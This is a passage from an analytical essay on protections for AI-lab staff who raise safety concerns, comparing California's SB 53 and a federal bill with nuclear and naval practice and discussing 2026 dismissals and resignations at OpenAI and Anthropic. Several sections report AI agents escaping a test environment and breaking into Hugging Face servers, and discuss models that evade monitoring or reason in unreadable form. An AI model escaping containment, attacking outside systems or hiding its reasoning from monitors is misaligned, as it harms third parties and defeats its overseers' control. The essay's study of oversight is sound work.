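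European protection covers only reports of legal breaches, but ignoring a serious danger may itself be a breach, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks. The directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so it will probably be of little use to an engineer employed in San Francisco.

### The federal bill

No US federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers. Senator Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on 15 May 2025, and the Senate sent it to its labour committee. It was still there in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's bill-tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential.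 Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, called this the proposal's best chance of a vote.

The U.S. Senate text would cover all three people in the example, since it includes contractors and former staff. It would protect reports about violations of federal law, security weaknesses that could let someone steal advanced AI, and failures to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. Aschenbrenner's memo about foreign spies would fit the second category. Staff could report to a manager, a regulator, law enforcement or any member of Congress, but not to the press. Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor and could take the case to a jury if there was no final decision after 180 days. Anyone who won would get their job back and double back pay. No contract could waive these rights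 or force the dispute into private arbitration.

The federal bill has no threshold of 50 casualties, which could matter in a case Sayidali and colleagues describe. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53's three kinds of catastrophic risk do not include danger to children from an ordinary product. Under the federal bill she could at least argue that this was a danger to public health or safety. If she showed that her objection contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove its reason.

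In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for the AI Whistleblower Initiative, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) criticize the words "failure to appropriately respond". They argue that an employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic. This somewhat overstates the burden, because the bill protects someone who reasonably believes that the response was inadequate. But the wording is still a problem for a person who reports a danger at once, as a sailor would, before the company has had time to respond.

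Gitau and colleagues identify other gaps in the bill. It does not protect reports of state law violations, so a report that a lab had broken its SB 53 framework would be protected only if the breach also involved a federal violation, a security weakness or a serious danger. It does not cover researchers at independent organisations who test a lab's models without pay from the lab. It also does not protect people who refuse an unlawful order, and it is unclear on whether a company may cancel a critic's equity.

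A different federal law could also weaken SB 53. An early version of the FRONTIER Act, a proposal to regulate advanced AI, would have displaced parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws, including the rules on transparency and incident reporting, according to the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace*. If a product engineer can report only violations, displacing those rules would remove most of what the engineer can report. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 4 December that the revised act and two other recent proposals leave stronger state laws in place.

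### Civilian nuclear workers

Since 1978, federal law has protected workers at American nuclear power stations from retaliation, whether they work for the plant's operator or a contractor. Under what is now section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act, they may report a suspected breach of nuclear safety law to their employer or the government, testify about it, or refuse to do unlawful work after telling the employer why. Workers who suffer retaliation have 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, which can order the employer to reinstate them with back pay. The worker and the employer have much the same burdens of proof as under SB 53.

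The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, has a rule against retaliation, 10 CFR 50.7. A worker who suffers retaliation can seek a remedy through the Department of Labor, and the NRC can fine the company or suspend or revoke its licence. The rule also forbids agreements that would discourage a worker from going to the NRC. SB 53 does not require AI labs to hold a comparable licence that could be suspended or revoked.

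Section 211 excludes contractors in the naval nuclear propulsion programme. A welder at a civilian power station can use it, but a welder working for a Naval Reactors contractor must rely on other laws.

The NRC also has a differing professional opinions procedure for its own staff, not plant workers. An engineer or inspector who disagrees with an agency position and has failed to settle the matter informally can submit a written opinion. A panel reviews it, with one member chosen from names the dissenter suggests. A senior manager considers the panel's report and gives a written decision, which the dissenter can appeal to a higher official.

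Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the procedure in 2013. He argued that the plant should stop running until its owner had shown that the reactors could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The agency reviewed and rejected his opinion, then rejected his appeal the following year, but people with the authority to order a shutdown gave him written reasons. As at Naval Reactors, the dissent reached a decision-maker, though in this case it came after the agency had taken its position.

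### Sailors

The Military Whistleblower Protection Act of 1988 protects service members who report a violation of law, gross mismanagement, abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They may tell an inspector general, a member of Congress or someone in their chain of command, among others. A superior may not respond with a bad evaluation, a blocked promotion or a punitive transfer. Since 2019, military law has also made deliberate retaliation a crime.

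A sailor who suffers retaliation normally has a year to complain to an inspector general. If the investigation supports the complaint, the Navy can correct the sailor's record and discipline the superior. The sailor cannot sue the Navy for damages under the act, whereas an AI researcher could sue a lab in California.

The act is designed for serious reports rather than everyday forceful backup. A reactor operator who asks why the coolant temperature is drifting has probably not reported a substantial and specific danger. If the officer takes offence and gives the operator the worst watches for a month, the act may not apply. Sailors depend on their training and their captain for protection in such small disputes.

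### Protection, speaking and listening

A law can forbid employers to punish people for speaking up without requiring anyone to speak up or to act on what they hear. The four systems divide these three obligations differently.

| | Who must speak | What the listener must do |
|---|---|---|
| AI labs in California | The company must report critical safety incidents; employees have no duty under SB 53 | Send monthly updates and inform directors each quarter, for reports through the anonymous channel |
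| AI companies in the EU | Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents; the AI Act puts no such duty on individual staff | Follow up and reply within three months |
| Civilian nuclear plants | Directors and responsible officers must report defects that could create a substantial safety hazard | Promptly correct conditions that could affect safety |
| The Navy | Sailors must obey standing orders to report, and naval regulations require them to report offences | Resolve an objection before continuing, according to nuclear training |

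In the nuclear industry and the Navy, these duties to speak up come mostly from rules about running the plant or ship. The whistleblower laws only forbid employers and superiors to retaliate. The Navy did not use the Military Whistleblower Protection Act to discipline Seacrest for his silence on Greeneville.

Protection from punishment would also have done little to make OpenAI executives act on the warning about weak monitoring that two employees e-mailed them. If the two were covered employees with reasonable cause for alarm, SB 53 would forbid OpenAI to punish them for the e-mails, but it would not require the executives to reply or delay the tests. If they had used the anonymous channel instead, OpenAI would have had to send them monthly updates and show the report to its directors within about three months, but the tests could have finished by then.

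Reporting a danger to the Attorney General might not stop the work either. The Attorney General can sue a large developer that breaks its framework, but LawAI finds no clear mandate for the office to intervene over a danger that involves no violation of law. From 2027, the office must send the governor and legislature an anonymized yearly summary of the reports it has reviewed from covered employees. SB 53 does not require the summary to include how the companies responded.

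## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company says they broke its rules on sensitive information, while the three researchers say it punished them for putting safety first and for working with outside safety groups. Neither side has published enough evidence for an outsider to tell who is right.

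In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face. The company brought in METR, a non-profit that assesses the risk of people losing control of AI, and METR published a detailed report on the incident in late August.

Korbak and Balesni worked on OpenAI's side of the investigation, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. None of them was an executive, but Korbak had helped write the company's safety strategy, Wang had helped lead its work on safety cases, and Balesni was discussing his project with board members.

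### The first reports and the letter

The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. Its sources alleged that the three researchers had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). The same day, an OpenAI spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*) and had uncovered a pattern of misconduct.

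The researchers answered a week later, on 8 October, by publishing a four-page letter to three bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI: the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They said they had not told the press about their dismissals and would have preferred to stay out of the news. Each also posted a personal statement on X.

### Korbak and the outside investigators

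Korbak was OpenAI's technical point of contact for METR. He says the company called him into a meeting with its head of safety, who told him the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out of the building. Forlini (2026) quotes his reply, "Talking to METR was my job," in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. By his account, it did not say which remark or message it objected to, gave no other reason and put nothing in writing.

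The joint letter is more guarded. Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI had never had an investigation like this one and was making up its policies as the work went on. They say Korbak "made every effort" to follow those policies "as they then stood", which allows that he may have broken one by mistake. The wording also raises the possibility that OpenAI judged him by a rule it had not yet written, or had not explained to him. OpenAI calls the policies clear. Comparing the disputed message with the text of the policy on that day would probably settle the question.

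In an invented example, METR asks whether a monitor was running during a certain hour of the test. The monitor was running but could not see one kind of network traffic, so a bare "yes" could mislead. A full answer would describe a weakness that an attacker could use and a competitor would like to know about. If the contact waits for a lawyer to approve the wording, the answer may arrive after METR has finished its report, or it may leave out the weakness. If the contact answers at once, they may disclose a secret without permission.

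METR and Redwood Research called their joint investigation "brief", according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A short investigation leaves little time for approvals. That would help explain a hasty disclosure, if there was one, but it would not show that OpenAI allowed the disclosure.

### Balesni and the other AI companies

Balesni worked partly on "monitorability", meaning how well people can tell what a model is doing and why. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a developer can search that text for signs of deception or cheating. The text may become less informative as models change, and a company could also design a model that does much of its reasoning in a form nobody can read. If such a model performed better, rival companies would be under pressure to copy it.

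A company acting alone has a weak reason to hold back, so Balesni was working on commitments between companies not to let monitorability decline. This required him to talk to people outside OpenAI. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and top executives and believed senior people supported it. He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

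In his post on X, he says OpenAI told him in the exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this as a hint that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, and he denies ever sharing any. The letter defends his contacts with other companies, but the complaint he reports was about safety organisations, so OpenAI may have objected to different conversations from the ones he has explained.

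If his managers knew what he was sending and to whom, he has a strong defence. But executives can support a project without seeing every document, and an employee who decides for himself which details are sensitive may judge differently from the company. The researchers do not name any executive or board member who backed the work, and none has publicly confirmed or denied backing it.

In response to rumours inside the company, all three also deny being the source for an article in The Information on 1 September about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model and the concerns it had raised. They say the article was about supposed new designs that would be harder to monitor, and that it damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. This is a sensible argument that they had no motive to leak, but only an investigation of who spoke to the reporter could rule anyone out. They had also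 heard that colleagues were talking about a "shared board-level memo", which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

### Wang and the executive's inbox

Wang's case, which has no obvious connection to METR, concerns access to an executive's e-mail that OpenAI had given her so that she could help with recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department did not. She could not remove it herself, and her mail program showed both people's messages in one inbox without marking whose they were.

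She then opened a sensitive message meant for the executive, which she says was an accident. She told the executive within minutes and again asked IT to remove her access. She says OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed that e-mail.

Her account is the easiest of the three to check, because nearly every step should have left a record: the first request to IT, when she opened the message, her note to the executive, and the second request. Mail logs might show whether she had opened one such message or many. If her account is complete, OpenAI dismissed her for a mistake that its own IT department had made likely and that she reported at once. Her colleagues could reasonably conclude that it is safer to close the message and say nothing. The Navy tries to avoid teaching that lesson by not assigning blame in its critiques, although it does punish people for serious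 failures.

OpenAI says there was more to it.

### OpenAI's reply

An unnamed research leader sent staff a memo on Wednesday 7 October, the day before the three researchers made their letter public. OpenAI gave NPR a copy of the memo. In it, the research leader "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company had evidently received the letter before its public release, since the memo responds to its recommendations.

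The three researchers recommended that OpenAI keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, keep its most advanced models monitorable, and let staff discuss safety openly with one another and with outside researchers. They also asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside groups. OpenAI agreed, which reduced the dispute over policy, but it conceded nothing about the dismissals.

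On 9 October OpenAI said in a statement on X that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (2026).

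OpenAI gave reporters a little more detail, telling NPR that all three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. This implies that their work with the group was at least part of the problem. Forlini notes that, in its answer to Fortune, the company did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident. The two answers do not contradict each other, but they leave it unclear how much Korbak's conversations with METR counted against him.

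### What both sides have kept back

| | OpenAI has not disclosed | The researcher has not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Which messages to METR broke a rule, and when it made the rule | The messages, or any written permission to send them |
| Balesni | What he is supposed to have shared, and with whom | Who approved his outside work, and what he removed from the documents |
| Wang | Whether she did anything wrong apart from opening the message | The subject of the message, and how long she kept her access |

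OpenAI has also not explained who carried out its investigation, who decided on the dismissals, or whether anyone else had done the same things and kept their job. The last point could matter most, because the rule would look like a pretext if Korbak's colleagues were sending METR similar material and OpenAI dismissed only him. The researchers' explanation would be much weaker if OpenAI had dismissed a sales manager for the same kind of disclosure.

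There may be legitimate reasons for the silence. Employers seldom publish the evidence against people they dismiss, and a full account might reveal the information OpenAI wants to protect. The researchers may still owe the company confidentiality. Balesni invited OpenAI to write to the three of them with any specific concerns, which would at least let them answer without a public disclosure. He predicted that OpenAI would not write.

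Both sides could be telling the truth as they see it. Someone may break a rule on information while doing useful safety work, and a company may enforce a real rule more eagerly against an employee it finds inconvenient. A court can sometimes work out why an employee was fired by asking what the employer would have done if the employee had never raised a concern. That is harder here because the letter does not identify a warning that any of the three gave to a superior before being dismissed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in 2024, could point to the security memo he had sent to board members in 2023.

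OpenAI accused Aschenbrenner, too, of leaking to outside researchers, and he defended himself in much the same way. Wang wrote that the three "were not the first" to leave OpenAI in suspicious circumstances. The cases may be similar because OpenAI uses secrecy rules to get rid of critics. Safety researchers may also break those rules more often than other staff, because they have more reason to talk to outsiders and sharing drafts is common in their field.

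By early December, it appeared that none of the three had sued and that the oversight bodies they wrote to had not replied publicly. METR declined to comment on the dismissals. If Korbak sued, the law might not help him much, because California's SB 53 protects reports to managers and public authorities, and METR is neither.

### Has OpenAI frightened its staff?

Korbak and colleagues claim that the abrupt dismissals, and the rumours that followed, have made their former coworkers afraid to speak. Wang wrote on X that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why."

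The dismissals could discourage the remaining staff from speaking up whatever OpenAI's motives were, because staff will act on what they believe happened. Even if the company has excellent evidence against all three researchers, an engineer who knows only that Korbak talked to METR and lost his job has a reason to avoid METR. OpenAI could reduce that fear without publishing anyone's personnel file by telling staff what kind of disclosure it objected to and which rule forbids it.

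There is little evidence for the effect so far. The three quote no current employee, and they wrote about a week after losing their jobs, so they could describe only the first reactions. They also have an interest in showing that the company treated them badly. Their claim is still plausible. Frightened staff would be unlikely to volunteer to be quoted, and in the European airline survey, fear of punishment kept many flight attendants quiet.

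It would help to know exactly what people have stopped doing. OpenAI's rule is working as intended if an engineer no longer sends internal documents to friends at a non-profit without permission, but the company is less safe than before if that engineer also no longer tells a manager that a monitor is unreliable. The letter treats both as parts of one open culture, and a survey would need separate questions about each.

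Several kinds of evidence could confirm or weaken the claim:

- An outside body could survey staff anonymously, asking how often they had a safety concern since October, whether they voiced it, and what stopped them if they did not. The same survey at another lab would show whether OpenAI is unusual.
- OpenAI could publish the number of safety concerns that reach its Compliance team each month, starting well before October. A fall would suggest fear, unless there were also fewer problems to report. A rise would be hard to interpret, because the Hugging Face incident gave people more to worry about.
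- Outside evaluators could compare how freely staff answer their questions now with how freely they answered METR in August.
- Safety staff who resign could say whether the dismissals influenced them, though people who leave are not typical of those who stay.

OpenAI holds the most useful records but has not published them. Public behaviour is less reliable evidence. In July, 394 OpenAI employees signed an open letter calling for AI companies to be able to slow development down. The letter used the word "pacing", which Wang had coined. If far fewer employees signed a similar letter now, that could reflect fear, or just disagreement with the new letter.

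### An evaluator outside the company, an admiral inside the Navy

A submarine captain can include everything in a letter to the Director of Naval Reactors without breaking secrecy rules, though a full account may embarrass the captain. The Director's headquarters approved the reactor plant's design, the people who read the letter are cleared to know the plant's secrets, and the Director can order a repair.

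Korbak had to deal with people who worked for a different organisation. OpenAI chose which records METR and Redwood could examine, and neither group could order the company to change anything. METR's influence came mainly from what it could publish, and the prospect of publication also makes a company nervous about telling it too much. A researcher in Korbak's position has to answer an investigator's questions completely while being as careful as his employer wants, and only his employer can dismiss him.

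The Navy is at least as strict about outsiders. An officer who sent classified reactor data to an independent group of engineers without authority would risk prison, and good intentions would be a weak defence. Balesni's work has even less of a naval equivalent. The closest might be an officer who discusses limits on reactor design with another country's navy, and nobody would expect that officer to decide alone what to leave out of the documents.

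Naval Reactors manages with little outside help because it is somewhat independent of the people it checks. Its representative in a shipyard reports to headquarters, so a shipyard manager who dislikes a report cannot dismiss the person who wrote it. OpenAI's contact with METR, however, was an OpenAI employee while METR was investigating the company. Employees can speak more frankly to OpenAI's internal bodies that can receive secrets, such as the Safety and Security Committee, than to METR, but those bodies belong to the company whose conduct is in question. Naval Reactors has a milder version of this weakness, since its staff may share assumptions that an outsider would challenge.

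The Navy has sometimes given outsiders access to its internal reports. In 1991, congressional auditors read incident reports from its prototype reactors, and the sailors who had written them did not have to leak them. OpenAI has since tried something similar.

### The evaluators who came in November

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would examine the company's safety work from inside. The pilot's protocols give assessors a secure workspace on OpenAI's premises and cover discussions with employees, disputes and publication. They do not explain what, if anything, Korbak did wrong, but the next employee who has to answer an assessor's questions should have a written procedure to consult.

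Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which a team of six will look for attempts by models to subvert the methods used to control them. The team will examine training, testing and the use of models by OpenAI's own staff, within agreed limits on what it can see. (Balesni was a founding member of Apollo before he joined OpenAI.) Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a project in which Transluce staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behaviour.

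Bringing evaluators inside the company makes it easier for staff to be candid with them, but it also gives the company more say over what they see and publish. Apollo got OpenAI to agree to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so if OpenAI withholds something important, readers should at least learn that there was a gap.

The three researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much less access. OpenAI has not ended that work. It is harder to judge whether auditors have lost access, because the pilot is smaller than what Sam Altman promised on 12 September, which was to give independent evaluators access like that of OpenAI's employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the pilot falls far short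 of that promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, although he praises the choice of organisations and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them.

No public evidence links the narrower access to the dismissals. OpenAI's agents had just broken out of a test environment, so the company had other reasons to be careful about who could see its systems. The assessors may soon know more than anyone else outside OpenAI about the mood there, because they will be asking its staff the kind of questions that Korbak used to answer.

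## Resignations and public warnings from AI staff in 2026

OpenAI forced Korbak, Balesni and Wang to leave. Other AI researchers left by choice in 2026 and used their departures to criticise their employers. A resignation puts some pressure on a company because the company loses the person's work and the public tends to believe someone who has just given up a well-paid job. It may also make colleagues reconsider why they are staying. But a person who has resigned can no longer read the company's test results or tell a manager to stop a training run.

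Two researchers resigned in February. Mrinank Sharma, a safety lead at Anthropic, wrote in a public letter quoted by PC Gamer that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He gave no example of a decision that had gone wrong. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week, as it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and wrote in The New York Times that the company might eventually exploit what people had confided to the chatbot. Neither company is known to have changed its plans in response. Far more people heard about Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September.

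### What Coxon claimed

Coxon, who was 27, had worked for three years, mostly at OpenAI, on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He still owned shares in OpenAI. His job was to make models more capable, and he was not an executive or a safety specialist.

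He announced his resignation late on 8 September in seven posts on X. He wrote that both companies were racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and "gambling with our lives". He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

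Coxon also wrote that AI executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press and "express fear privately". His colleagues could confirm or deny this because it was a claim about their own beliefs. His forecast that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade was much harder to check.

Coxon's interviews were milder than his posts. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its rivals, but expected that a company under pressure to race would eventually "cut corners". *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) summarises a WIRED interview in which he called Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" of his two employers. He also said that current AI was not a threat to civilisation. His complaint that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly therefore seems to have been about its taking part in the race at all, rather than about any careless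 act.

It is not publicly known whether he raised this with his managers before he left. By his own account they already understood the danger, so a warning would have told them nothing new. He could still have asked for something specific, such as delaying a particular training run, and their answer would have helped show how Anthropic treats objections.

He had evidently planned to make the resignation public. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before his first post, according to *I Agree With Jacob* by the blogger paddo (2026). Critics took this as a sign of a coordinated campaign. There may have been one, but people who resign to be heard also have good reason to contact a reporter first.

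### Critics who wanted evidence

Coxon did not reveal any secret or accuse anyone of a particular act. Ian Krietzberg, a reporter at Puck News, said Coxon was "not blowing the whistle on either OpenAI or Anthropic". Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, quotes this and similarly complains that Coxon published no e-mails and did not describe an occasion when leaders saw a warning sign and ignored it. Forlini thinks Coxon might already have brought about some change if he had been more specific.

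This criticism is mostly fair. Regulators could do little with his posts because he had not told them which project to examine. But Forlini goes too far in writing that he offered no remedy. In his sixth post, he suggested that avoiding disaster might require a temporary ban on improving what models can do, which CTech's *Gambling with our lives* also reports. He told WIRED that Anthropic and OpenAI could start by agreeing on limits to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, and that international agreements could follow.

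Documents also would not have settled his main point, that nobody should be building superintelligence yet. An e-mail can prove a narrower claim, such as that a manager skipped a test.

### The colleagues who agreed with him

Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. A spokesperson cited its tests for dangerous abilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy, and said the company wanted a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to pace the release of powerful models. None of this contradicted Coxon, who had not said that Anthropic's safeguards were worse than other companies'.

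Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that his former colleague Coxon was correct and that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for controlling superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*. He considered the risk from current models low. Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on oversight of AI systems, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, also supported Coxon's account.

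None of the three is known to have suffered any consequence. That is to Anthropic's credit, but it was an easy test of the company's tolerance, because they were saying more bluntly what its leaders had already said. According to paddo, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a CNN interview on 13 September that he agreed with most of what Coxon had written. By early October Anthropic had warned of existential risks to humanity in the papers for its planned share sale, according to a headline in The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). A much harder test would be an employee saying publicly that Amodei had been wrong to approve a particular model.

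Amodei's agreement also had limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published the day before the CNN interview, he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Coxon had suggested that a halt might be necessary. paddo concludes that the two agreed about the danger but disagreed about who should be in control. This seems right. Amodei had heard Coxon's objection and largely accepted it, but he went on building models.

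Some sceptics distrust all such warnings. They see talk of extinction as a way for AI companies to make their products seem all-powerful, as Huamani (2026) notes in *‘Gambling with our lives’*. Coxon denied that his posts were a marketing stunt, and he had given up his Anthropic shares. Hubinger and Marks had not resigned, so a sceptic has more reason to question their motives. However, companies rarely try to raise their share price by warning investors that their products may kill them.

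### Testimony in New York

On 5 October Coxon testified at a hearing of the New York City Council, whose speaker, Julie Menin, had invited AI whistleblowers. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, were also due to speak. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after Menin's office warned that the council could subpoena them. Meta had already agreed. The council subpoenaed SpaceX's AI business, but a spokesperson for Menin expected nobody from the company to attend, according to *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026).

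Coxon told the council that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path, and that this could end in extinction. He said the companies "run on a startup mindset: Move fast, break things, fix them later", as quoted in ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with his statement to WIRED a month earlier that he did not think Anthropic was cutting corners. In his testimony to the council, he may have been describing the industry as a whole or thinking mainly of OpenAI.

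Menin asked each company's representative to estimate the probability of catastrophe. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she did not know, and that it did not matter whether it was 1%, 10% or 20% because none of these was "remotely acceptable". She also said companies should not train models unless they could make an extremely strong case that people would keep control of them. Menin called the answer flippant. Her answer was more useful than a percentage would have been, because it gave OpenAI's staff a public standard to quote if they doubt a training run.

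Menin has also proposed a law that would give whistleblowers a share of any fine an AI company pays for a violation they report. Coxon would have received nothing under it, because he did not allege a violation. Menin invited anyone who knows of a specific violation to come forward, confidentially if they preferred.

### How much one resignation changed

Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September, compared with about six million for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 and one million for Sharma's, according to paddo. Three US senators from opposite ends of the AI debate then backed the same bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). In Britain, the former minister Darren Jones called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Within days, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all said that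 AI development needed to slow down.

Coxon was only partly responsible for all this. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published a warning shortly before and said he expected developers to slow down voluntarily, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on a ban on superintelligence. Most importantly, OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face that summer, so people who had never thought about AI escaping human control could now picture it. When the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google with a similar warning in May 2023, ChatGPT was five months old and the public was mostly astonished by it, according to Fortune (2026).

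paddo gives most of the credit to Hubinger and the others who confirmed what Coxon had said. This is plausible, since a company can dismiss one unhappy former employee more easily than its own head of alignment science. It does not explain the first few million views, though, which must have come before many readers had seen the replies.

Coxon had less effect on what he objected to. In late September President Trump, who has called fears about AI a "hoax", signed an agreement under which AI companies take voluntary steps and largely police themselves. The companies kept training stronger models. According to Nolan, on the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that it had started training one significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model.

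### The July letter

Six weeks before Coxon resigned, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" the automated development of AI. According to Nolan, more than 1,300 people had signed by September, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic.

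Hundreds signed this letter, whereas no current OpenAI employee had put a name to the "right to warn" letter in June 2024. One reason must be some safety in numbers, as a company cannot easily fire hundreds of its researchers. Another is that the signers asked for much less. They wanted tools for slowing down, which governments might use later, and did not accuse their employers of anything. Amodei signed it, as did Jared Kaplan, another of Anthropic's founders.

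Anthropic's chief executive signed the letter, so it can hardly count as a challenge to the company's leadership. The signers were addressing a problem that no single company could solve, because if one lab slows down, its rivals may overtake it. Even an executive who wants to slow down therefore has a reason to ask the government to impose rules on every company. But the same reasoning gives each company an excuse to carry on until the government acts. An employee who wanted Anthropic to stop a particular training run the following week would have needed a different letter, and probably would have collected fewer signatures.

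Nolan suggests that the letter was partly why OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training over the summer. But the pauses let the companies investigate their models' break-ins, which they would have had to do anyway.

### Anonymous fears about unreleased models

The Axios article *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* drew on more than two dozen sources. It reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had internal models that were far more powerful than their public ones and hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

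OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but added that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. The attack on Hugging Face supports this point, because OpenAI had not released the model that carried it out. Employees who persuade their company to keep a model internal therefore still have to worry about whether it can escape.

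These sources' warning is more concrete than Coxon's because they described existing models and problems found in tests. But readers do not know which models failed or what those models did, and two dozen sources cannot show what share of several thousand employees is worried. The sources had good reason to remain anonymous, since neither OpenAI's policy nor California's SB 53 protects people who go to the press.

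It is not known how many of them had first taken their fears to a manager. If most had and got nowhere, the article would be evidence that the companies' internal channels were failing, but if most had not, it would suggest staff did not trust the channels enough to try them.

### A broken monitor and a dangerous race

Some of the people who spoke up in 2026 had found a fixable fault, while others objected to what their company was doing, no matter how well it did it. The table also includes the two OpenAI employees who complained about monitoring before the Hugging Face attack.

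| Who spoke | Objection | Whom they told first | Known cost | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two OpenAI employees | Tests of new models had too little monitoring | Top executives | None | Nothing before the attack, by their account |
| Signers of the July letter | AI development may need slowing, and nobody has the tools | The US government, publicly | None | Lab leaders endorsed a slowdown in September |
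| Jacob Coxon | The race to superintelligence | Not known | His job and his unvested shares | Wide attention and a council hearing, but no halt to training |
| Hubinger, Marks and Benton | Shared Coxon's fears | Not known | None | Made his account harder to dismiss |
| Axios's sources | Unreleased models are hard to control | Not known | None | Both companies said they might slow down |

The e-mails about monitoring are the closest parallel to a naval watchstander's challenge. A reactor operator objects to a particular action, to the person who can stop it, while there is still time. The officer can check the instrument, and both will probably know within minutes who was right. The OpenAI executives could have checked the monitoring just as easily.

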